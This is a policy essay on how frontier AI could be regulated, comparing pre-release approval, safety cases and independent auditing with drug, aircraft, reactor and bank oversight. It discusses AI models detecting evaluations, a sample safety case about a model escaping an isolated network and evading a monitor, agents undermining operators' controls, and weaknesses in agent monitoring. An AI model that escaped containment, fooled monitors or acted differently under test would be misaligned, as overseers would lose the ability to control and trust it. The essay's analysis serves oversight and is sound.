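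Congress has never set numerical risk limits for reactors. The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of the public and leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide what that means. A similar division of labour would suit AI, but "adequate" is too vague for an agency that may have to resist a powerful industry. Congress could instead adopt a principle like the NRC's comparison with everyday dangers, and have the AI agency turn it into numerical limits after public consultation.

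As a rough illustration, suppose Congress treated all of frontier AI as one reactor and everyone in the world as its neighbour. AI could then add no more than 5 in 10 million to each person's yearly risk of death. Covid-19 killed roughly 1 in 400 people, so the highest allowable chance of AI causing an equally deadly pandemic would be about 1 in 5,000 per year (400 × 5 in 10 million), assuming AI posed no other danger. Counting deaths by the advisory committee's 1980 formula would lower that limit almost thirtyfold, to about 1 in 145,000. Research on AI cannot determine which figure is right, because the choice depends on how much worse people think it is for 20 million to die at once than separately.

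The companies that signed the White House accord don't have to wait for Congress. Each company's minimum standards are due by the end of January and could include the highest risk the company is willing to impose on the public.

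## Requiring proof of safety before release

A limit on risk does little unless someone has to show that a product stays within it. For new medicines, airliners and reactors, American law requires the company to show this before the public is exposed to the danger. No federal law requires the same of frontier AI developers, although in 2026 the government began reviewing some models before release, with the developers' agreement.

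### How drugs, aircraft and reactors win approval

A new drug first goes through three to six years of laboratory and animal research, according to FDA's *Drug Approval*. The company must then apply to the FDA before giving the drug to anyone. The agency has 30 days to review the animal results and the trial plan, and it can order a "clinical hold" if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk. Holds are rare, and reviewers more often suggest improvements. FDA's *Step 3* gives typical figures for the trials that follow.

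| Phase | Participants | Length | Purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Look for side effects and signs of benefit | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug works, and find rarer harms | 25–30% |

At these rates, only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter trials pass all three phases. A company whose drug passes then sends the FDA its results, traditionally from two large controlled trials, though the law also allows one trial with supporting evidence. Reviewers examine the drug's safety and effectiveness, its label and the quality of its manufacture, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. The FDA aims to decide on most standard drugs within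 10 months and priority drugs within 6. It can reject a drug or approve it with conditions, such as further studies.

An aircraft manufacturer first agrees with the FAA on which rules the design must meet. If the design has a novel feature that the rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The manufacturer then uses calculations, ground tests and flight tests to show that the design complies with each rule. Airbus, for example, had to prove that a full A380 could be evacuated within 90 seconds through half its exits, and in 2006 it got 873 people out in 78 seconds.

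The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires an aircraft to pass structural checks and ground tests before its official flight tests. According to the FAA's *How it Works*, the agency inspects prototypes, oversees the flights and finally issues a type certificate, which approves the design and all its parts. The FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking, an arrangement that failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX.

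A company that wants to run a reactor sends the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a long analysis of the site, the design, possible accidents and emergency plans. Traditionally, it needs a permit to build the plant and a licence to operate it. A newer procedure combines the two, but before it loads fuel, the company must still prove that it built what the NRC approved. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a combined licence in 2008 and received it in 2012. The NRC allowed them to load fuel in the first new reactor in 2022, after long construction delays.

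All three procedures put the burden of proof on the applicant and give the authority power to refuse. They also specify most of the required evidence in advance, so a company can't run many tests and then submit only the favorable ones. Each has at least one checkpoint long before the public uses the product, such as the FDA's review before the first human trial.

A regulator can still approve an unsafe product when the evidence for its safety rests on a wrong assumption. The FAA wrote special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787, and Boeing estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries failed in January 2013, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two failures in that time would have been about 1 in 20,000. The FAA grounded the aircraft until Boeing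 redesigned the battery installation.

### Where the FDA's method does not fit AI

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, has examined whether the agency's method would work for AI. His preliminary essay *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), written before a joint paper with Carson Ezell, defines approval regulation as required experiments combined with a veto. A regulator with a veto but no required experiments has little to base its decision on, and if the regulator has no veto, a company can ignore bad results.

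The combination also leads companies to run more experiments, because the regulator usually demands stronger evidence than they would demand of themselves. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a rich company has to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug. This incentive should be at least as strong for AI developers, whose models go out of date within months.

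Other conditions are harder to meet. A drug regulator knows which molecule it is approving, but an AI model can have many modified versions, some made by other companies. Requiring approval for every version would overwhelm the agency with applications, but requiring it only for the original could leave a dangerous modification unreviewed.

The regulator also has to know who is developing the product and whether they have run the required experiments. Developers would be harder to find if cheaper methods let small groups build comparable models. Even drug companies often neglect experiments once they have permission to sell. Carpenter cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. An AI agency should therefore get the important evidence before it allows a release.

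Carpenter thinks perhaps the most important obstacle is the lack of established warning signs for catastrophe. Doctors know how a drug can damage the liver, and they can measure the damage and count cases among thousands of patients, but nobody has comparable knowledge of the ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe. He suggests that regulators develop scenarios, much as armed forces use war games, but avoid imposing the harshest rule whenever someone imagines a terrible outcome.

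The FDA sometimes approves drugs on indirect evidence, such as tumour shrinkage rather than longer survival. Carpenter thinks attempts to get past a model's safeguards might provide similar indirect evidence about AI. Companies' safety frameworks already use tests of dangerous abilities this way. But researchers can check whether patients whose tumours shrink live longer, while there have been too few AI catastrophes to check whether the AI tests predict them.

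Carpenter leaves open the possibility of requiring approval. He suggests that governments might start with registration and reporting, then use what they learn to design stricter rules. American drug regulation also grew stricter in stages. Carpenter acknowledges, though, that a severe enough disaster could leave no chance to correct the rules.

### Making the case that a system is safe

Because there is no agreed list of tests, regulators could require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

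Suppose an AI company wants to let a new model write and run code on the company's computers. A very small safety case, with invented figures, might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model will not connect to an outside computer without the company stopping it within one minute |
| Argument | It would have to get out of an isolated network and also escape the notice of a monitor that can cut it off |
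| Evidence about the network | An outside security firm searched for a way out for four weeks and found none |
| Evidence about the monitor | It caught 196 of 200 staged escape attempts |
| Assumptions | The staged attempts resemble real ones, and the two barriers will not fail for the same reason |

A reviewer can now challenge each part. The monitor missed 2% of the attempts, but with only 200 attempts the true miss rate could easily be more than 4%. The assumption about the two barriers matters even more, because if the same faulty software controls both, a single error could disable them together. The evidence also covers only use inside the company, so the company would need a different case for release.

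A regulator can reconcile this approach, in which the developer chooses how to make its argument, with the principle of settling the evidence in advance. It can set the claims that every developer must prove and a few compulsory tests, then let developers add whatever evidence suits their model. This would be easier to keep up to date than a long statutory list of tests.

A company required to prove that its system is safe may start from that conclusion and collect evidence to support it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the contractors and officials who prepared the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005 had assumed it was safe anyway, and had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. A safety case for AI needs a reviewer whose job is to find the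 weakest assumption, and who can reject the case.

### How good is the evidence from AI tests?

Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an AI model may be able to detect that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. Given one random transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

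The result weakens any approval that relies on a model's good behaviour in tests. It doesn't show that Gemini behaved differently when tested, and today's models may well be better at recognising tests. Regulators should want tests that closely resemble ordinary use, and a comparison of the results with how the model behaves after release.

Scores also depend on how testers run the model. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute let models work longer on simulated attacks, raising their limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write). Performance improved by up to 59%. A developer that tested only at the lower limit could report its results honestly and still understate how dangerous its model would be if an attacker let it run longer.

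OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it released before Astra, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack by itself under the conditions tested. However, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) acknowledges that benchmarks cannot cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. Failure in a test is therefore weaker evidence than success, since one success proves that the model has the ability.

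Tests can also become too easy. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the benchmark couldn't measure how far its abilities went beyond the hardest exercise. A perfect score can still prove that a model has crossed a danger threshold, but it can't show how strong the safeguards need to be. Regulators would have to keep writing harder tests and prevent developers from training on the answers. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, launched a programme that tests models on data it keeps from them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

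It is difficult even to decide what counts as a pass for AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight could miss a serious mistake it made along the way. There is still no standard process for such tests.

Current tests are good enough to justify refusing or restricting a model that shows a dangerous ability, but not to justify approval by themselves. An agency would also need evidence about safeguards and monitoring before approving a model, and it might allow only a limited release at first.

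### Voluntary review in the United States

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up a much weaker arrangement. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for AI companies. The agencies also had to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

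A participating developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The government also helps choose those partners, who can use the model to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure before attackers get it. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of AI models. It also defines covered models only by their cyber abilities, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model.

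On 3 August the White House announced that its voluntary AI testing framework was final, but it did not publish the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train models on them. It is harder to see why the procedure and the standard for passing should also be secret.

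The government had influenced a major release before the framework existed. In June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

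OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when it began a preview on 26 June. The preview included only about 20 partners, and the government had to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent specialists to Washington to answer its questions. The Commerce Department cleared the wider release, according to a Reuters report relayed in Outlook Business' *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6*. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

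OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary and contrasted it with Anthropic's situation, according to Fortune (2026). But the government had just used export controls against two Anthropic models, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would harm it. The episode gave the government something close to a veto without the safeguards that normally accompany one. OpenAI had no published standard to meet, and outsiders can't judge whether the tests justified either the restriction or its removal. The Associated Press reports that CAISI, now called CAISSI, has since stopped publishing its research.

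A law could make this process fairer to companies and safer for the public by requiring the agency to state its standard, decide by a deadline and give reasons that a company could challenge in court.

### The cost of delay

OpenAI objected that reviews like this one keep the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. Critics of the FDA have made a similar argument since the 1970s, when the pharmacologist William Wardell found that many drugs reached British patients years before American ones. He estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. This "drug lag" is easy to overlook because patients rarely know which unavailable medicine would have helped them. But practolol also shows why regulators wait, because it turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it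 from general use in the mid-1970s.

Congress later reduced the delay while keeping the requirement for proof. Before 1992, approval decisions took an average of 21 to 29 months, according to Pharmacy Times (2025). A law passed that year made drug companies pay fees, and the FDA used the money to hire reviewers and meet deadlines. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that patients had lost at most 56,000 years of life to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons.

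However, deadlines may have made drug approvals less safe. Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although FDA officials disputed the data. An AI agency should therefore have enough staff to meet its deadlines and the power to suspend a deadline when a developer leaves out important evidence.

Delay matters more for AI in that a model may soon be replaced. If a company replaces its best model every six months, a 30-day review takes up a sixth of the time that each model would be its best. But a review doesn't have to delay everyone equally. Hospitals and software companies could get a model early to repair their systems, as the June order intends, while the public waits. Developers could also give the agency access during the last weeks of their own testing, so that much of the review happens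 before the planned release date.

### Would approval protect the largest companies?

Expensive approval procedures favour companies that can afford them. NuScale, an American reactor developer, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing to apply for approval of one small reactor design. Carpenter argued in earlier work that a regulator can end up favouring established companies even if they have not captured it. When Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress to regulate AI in 2023, libertarian writers quickly attacked the idea of an FDA for AI.

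The agency could avoid much of this problem by reviewing only the most capable models. A company that can spend $1 billion a year on AI research can also afford to prepare a safety case. The government could reduce the fees for smaller companies that reach the threshold. The FDA, for example, waives its application fee, now more than $4 million, for a small company's first drug.

Requiring approval would burden developers of any size more heavily if they publish their models' weights. The agency would have to consider what anyone might do with a model that nobody can recall, and it might often refuse approval. People would then lose some of the research and competition that open models make possible. But exempting those models would let a developer avoid review by giving its product away. The requirement therefore has to apply whenever a company publishes a model, even if the company never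 sells it.

### Harm before release

Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model. Internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of a model before or without public release, can also endanger outsiders if the model has internet access. A model that helps build its successors could cause harm well before any customer uses it.

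In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The practices cover AI agents that undermine their operators' controls without being instructed to. According to ExecutiveGov, the recommended steps include shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming that agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government.

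A mandatory system could require approval earlier. An AI agency might review a company's security and safety plans before a very large training run, as the NRC reviews a reactor before construction. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the agency would have to rely on forecasts of its abilities. It could learn much more just before internal deployment, when the company can test the model and present a safety case for using it. Several American proposals from 2026, including the MONITOR Act, would require approval in some form.

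The FDA's procedure for allowing human trials would suit internal deployment better than its procedure for approving drugs for sale. An AI company could notify its regulator, wait 30 days and then go ahead unless the regulator objected. This would let a small staff concentrate on the most worrying cases, though they might miss some. Thirty days may be too long for a company that produces new versions of a model every week.

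An AI agency could handle those versions much as the NRC handles changes to reactors. An operator can change a licensed plant without NRC approval, unless the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident, or meets certain other criteria. The AI agency could approve the conditions under which a company uses its models, such as isolation and monitoring, and require a new review only when a model gains a dangerous ability or the company wants to loosen those conditions. The company would usually judge first whether a change was large enough to report, and it would have an incentive to decide that it wasn't.

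## Who checks the developer

If an AI company decides for itself whether a change to a model is worth reporting, someone needs to check its judgement. The checker could be a government tester, an employee of the company acting on the regulator's behalf, a private auditor, or a supervisor who monitors the company all year. In 2026, AI companies also began hosting embedded evaluators, outside examiners with continuing access to their models and staff.

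| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Access | Reports to | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers (UK AI Security Institute) | The government | Taxpayers | Whatever the company agrees to | The government and the company | The company decides |
| Manufacturer's staff (Boeing, for the FAA) | Boeing, with FAA approval since the 2020 reform | Boeing | Nearly complete | Boeing managers and the FAA | The FAA can refuse approval, if it hears of the problem |
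| Licensed private verifiers | Usually the developer, from an approved list | Usually the developer | Set by law or contract | The developer and the regulator | The developer can lose its certificate |
| Continuous supervisors (reactors and banks) | The regulator | Mostly the industry, through fees | A broad legal right | The regulator | Orders, fines or closure |
| Embedded evaluators (Anthropic and OpenAI) | The developer | Varies | Set by agreement | The developer, and the public after redactions | The company decides |

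Regulatory capture is a danger in all five. It sometimes works through money, as when an official hopes for a job in the industry. It can also work through sympathy, because people who spend years among a company's staff tend to adopt their view of what is reasonable.

### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute belongs to the government's technology department, so a company that dislikes its findings can't replace it with a more lenient tester. But like CAISI, its American counterpart, it sees only what the companies agree to show it.

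Companies welcome findings that are easy to act on. In July 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Keeping a model off the market for six months would cost a company far more, and neither body could order a company to do so.

A tester without legal powers may go easy on a company because it wants access to the next model. The British government has another reason to stay on good terms with developers, because in 2025 the department that runs the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore wider use of AI in public services. America's Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role, promoting and regulating nuclear power, until Congress split it. There is no public evidence that the institute has softened a finding, but a legal right to test models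 and publish the results would make it much less dependent on the companies' goodwill.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The FAA has long relied on manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Until 2009, the engineers who did this work at Boeing answered to FAA specialists. Under the system that followed, Boeing chose the engineers and they reported to Boeing managers. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 employees, and the FAA office that oversaw it had roughly 45.

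The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some steep manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. In the first design it acted only at high speed, could move the tail by 0.6 degrees, and needed two kinds of sensor reading to start. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. A single sensor could trigger the new version. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers later told investigators that they did not.

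The House transportation committee's 2020 report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test and did not report it. Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down the software, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

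In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the crash killed all 189 people aboard. The same failure on an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March killed 157.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the FAA's representatives who responded reported feeling undue pressure. Congress changed the rules for these representatives in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each one, Boeing may not interfere with their work, and the FAA has to review new safety-critical features itself before it can delegate them. The FAA also took back the final sign-off of each new 737 MAX, and returned part of that work to Boeing in September 2025. Even after the reform, an expert panel concluded in February 2024 that Boeing's managers still had opportunities to retaliate against the representatives.

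Delegation would appeal to an AI regulator because the developer's employees already understand the models and can see everything. The 737 MAX case suggests that delegation works only if the regulator has enough experts of its own to know which work to take back. CAISI, with about 30 people, does not have enough. The internal teams that AI companies promised under the White House accord are even less independent than Boeing's representatives were, because they have no duty to any regulator.

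### Licensed verifiers and regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different division of labour in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the result it wants, such as a limit on the risk from a model, and license private firms to devise ways of achieving it. Each AI company would have to hire one of these firms and follow its rules. The firms would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any firm that let its clients miss the target.

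This would ease the pay problem, since private firms can match the salaries of AI companies. But a company choosing among several verifiers may prefer a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results, which is difficult when the result is a rare catastrophe. If careless verification led to a disaster once in 50 years on average, a careless firm would have about an 82% chance (e^(−10/50)) of getting through its first decade without one. The government would therefore have to check the verifiers' work directly.

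In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) use game theory to study how a government should pay firms that check AI companies. They warn against paying these verifiers only for the violations they catch, because AI companies would adjust their behaviour to how hard the verifiers were looking, and verifiers would therefore earn little from better methods. They recommend paying verifiers by default and withholding payment when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. This requires a government that can find what the verifiers missed.

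California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, closely resembled Hadfield and Clark's scheme. Its original version would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. That protection would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, but it could have left victims without compensation if the certifier was careless. The bill stalled in committee that year. The version of AB 1405 that the state Assembly passed in 2025 was more modest. It would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

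Lawmakers have often dropped compulsory audits late in the process. CSIS reports that New York's RAISE Act initially included them but lost them after fierce opposition. California added them to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them before the final version, which only requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, which it approved in 2026. If a large state's rule covers models offered there, a developer can't easily avoid it by moving its offices. One such law could therefore affect the whole industry, though its value will depend on what the auditors have to examine.

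The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, proposed four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers in its January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest level, auditors would work for a limited time, see some private information, and take part of what the company says on trust. At the highest, they would monitor the company continuously and could detect deliberate deception, which might make their findings reliable enough for a treaty between rival countries. The public could judge from an audit's level how much it could have missed. Nat Purser, AVERI's US policy director, told AP that the institute wants audits to be compulsory for all frontier developers.

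Financial auditing has already had a scandal of this kind. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000, the year before Enron collapsed. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and required audit firms to change the lead partner on each audit every five years. It also created a board to inspect auditors. Fees on listed companies and brokers now fund the board. But companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

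### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing their auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013).

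About half the factories continued as before. For the rest, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit on particulates, a form of air pollution, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from replacing bad auditors.

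The factories also cut their pollution, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. The biggest polluters made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator usually closed factories or cut off their electricity only in extreme cases.

The lesson about incentives should carry over to AI fairly well, because evaluators who depend on a company for their next contract have the same reason to please it as Gujarat's auditors did. A public body could collect fees from the developers, assign the evaluators and have a second team repeat some of the tests. If the second team repeated a random fifth of them, an evaluator who falsified ten results would have an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

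The measurements carry over less well to AI. Two honest engineers with good instruments should get similar readings from a chimney, but two honest AI evaluators may get quite different results because one found a better way to draw out the model's abilities. Repeating a badly designed test would also repeat its mistake. Gujarat had many auditors who could do the same job, so assigning them at random had little downside. With only a few capable AI evaluators, a public body would probably have to match them to tasks by skill. The researchers also introduced the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how well each change would work alone.

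American AI developers also face no regulator with powers like those of Gujarat's. Honest reports might still embarrass a company or help someone sue it, but the fall in pollution in Gujarat is weak evidence that such reports would change a company's behaviour if no authority could act on them.

### Reactor inspectors and bank examiners

An annual audit can miss what happens between visits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at reactors in the late 1970s, and most sites now have at least two. The operator has to give them an office and let them go almost anywhere in the plant without warning. Industry fees cover nearly all of the NRC's costs, but the NRC pays the inspectors, and the operator can't choose or dismiss them. The NRC publishes their reports. Serious findings lead to more inspections, and the NRC can order the plant to shut down.

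The NRC forbids its inspectors to own shares in the companies they inspect, and normally moves them to another site after seven years. But capture can also happen above the inspectors. In late 2001 the agency's staff suspected dangerous cracks at the Davis-Besse plant and drafted an order to shut it by the end of December. The NRC instead let it run until February, and the acid damage in the reactor's lid was found as a result of that shutdown. The agency's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced the delay.

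Banks receive even closer attention. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest American bank groups. Supervisors read daily and weekly reports, meet managers regularly and can demand almost any document. They mainly judge whether a bank manages its own risks well, and investigate in depth when something looks wrong. A review that the New York Fed commissioned after the 2008 crisis found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as for similar banks, but they had not forced it to fix the problems.

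Peter Wills argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) that AI companies need supervision of this kind. A company can learn to pass a fixed test, but it is harder to prepare for a supervisor who can ask for anything. AI companies are complicated and change quickly, and some of the worst dangers could arise during internal use, when no release is due for review. Wills would let supervisors delay, modify or undo the release of a model.

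Supervisors have a great deal of discretion, which makes them easier to capture and makes capture harder to notice. Wills suggests moving supervisors between companies at least every five years, making them wait several years before taking a job at a company they supervised, and having them examine the same issue at several companies at once. Other agencies could also review the supervisors' work.

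A second experiment in Gujarat supports giving inspectors some discretion. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues doubled how often the regulator inspected certain factories but chose the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. They estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, because officials had some idea which factories polluted most. A sensible AI regulator might therefore choose its evaluators by a fixed procedure but let them decide what to investigate.

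Continuous supervision is expensive per company, but few companies develop frontier models. Placing 20 supervisors at each of five companies would require 100 people, about as many as the whole UK AI Security Institute employs. Spies could also use supervisors to reach a model, so supervisors should examine its weights at the company instead of taking a copy away.

### What has come of the September pledges

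On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring embedded evaluators into the company. Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would give such evaluators "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Amodei wanted the evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", but two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still seeking, as of 5 October, strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

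Anthropic has kept more of its promise so far. On 15 October it announced that a team from METR had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings. METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

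Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. Those in the lowest of its three tiers need its approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's first choice as embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should not depend on the company financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but the partnership still gives it a reason to avoid a damaging report. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies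 they assess.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks are narrower than the September promise suggested.

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Unapproved staff can't discuss substance with it until OpenAI is told |
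| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run in the first phase |
| Transluce | Judge OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's pilot there lasts six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access. But Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will publish which requests the company refused, and will give its full report to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These protections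 are useful because the board can overrule the managers whose work Transluce is judging.

Access to employees is a particular weakness. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. But its employees may be reluctant to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three of them for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of the three believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this.

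thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. For a bank examiner that would be a central task. It is also something an outsider could check without solving the scientific problem of how to test a model.

Evaluators can publish unwelcome findings even without legal powers. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the size and wording of a survey Anthropic had relied on. METR has also reported weaknesses in the systems both companies use to monitor their AI agents, after three-week tests at each. These findings put some pressure on the companies to improve, but the companies can ignore them or end the arrangements.

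### The shortage of people outside the companies

Even with better rules, there would at first be too few people to apply them. Most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models excuses a developer from using an outside evaluator if the developer has searched properly and can't find a qualified one.

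The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how little capacity outsiders have to check developers. METR sent two people to OpenAI, and another organisation sent one. They had six days on site in total, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), an article in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

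Some protections against capture and leaks make the shortage worse. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but prevent the comparisons between companies that Wills recommends. Long waiting periods before an evaluator can join a developer would discourage some good candidates, though paying evaluators well while they wait would help.

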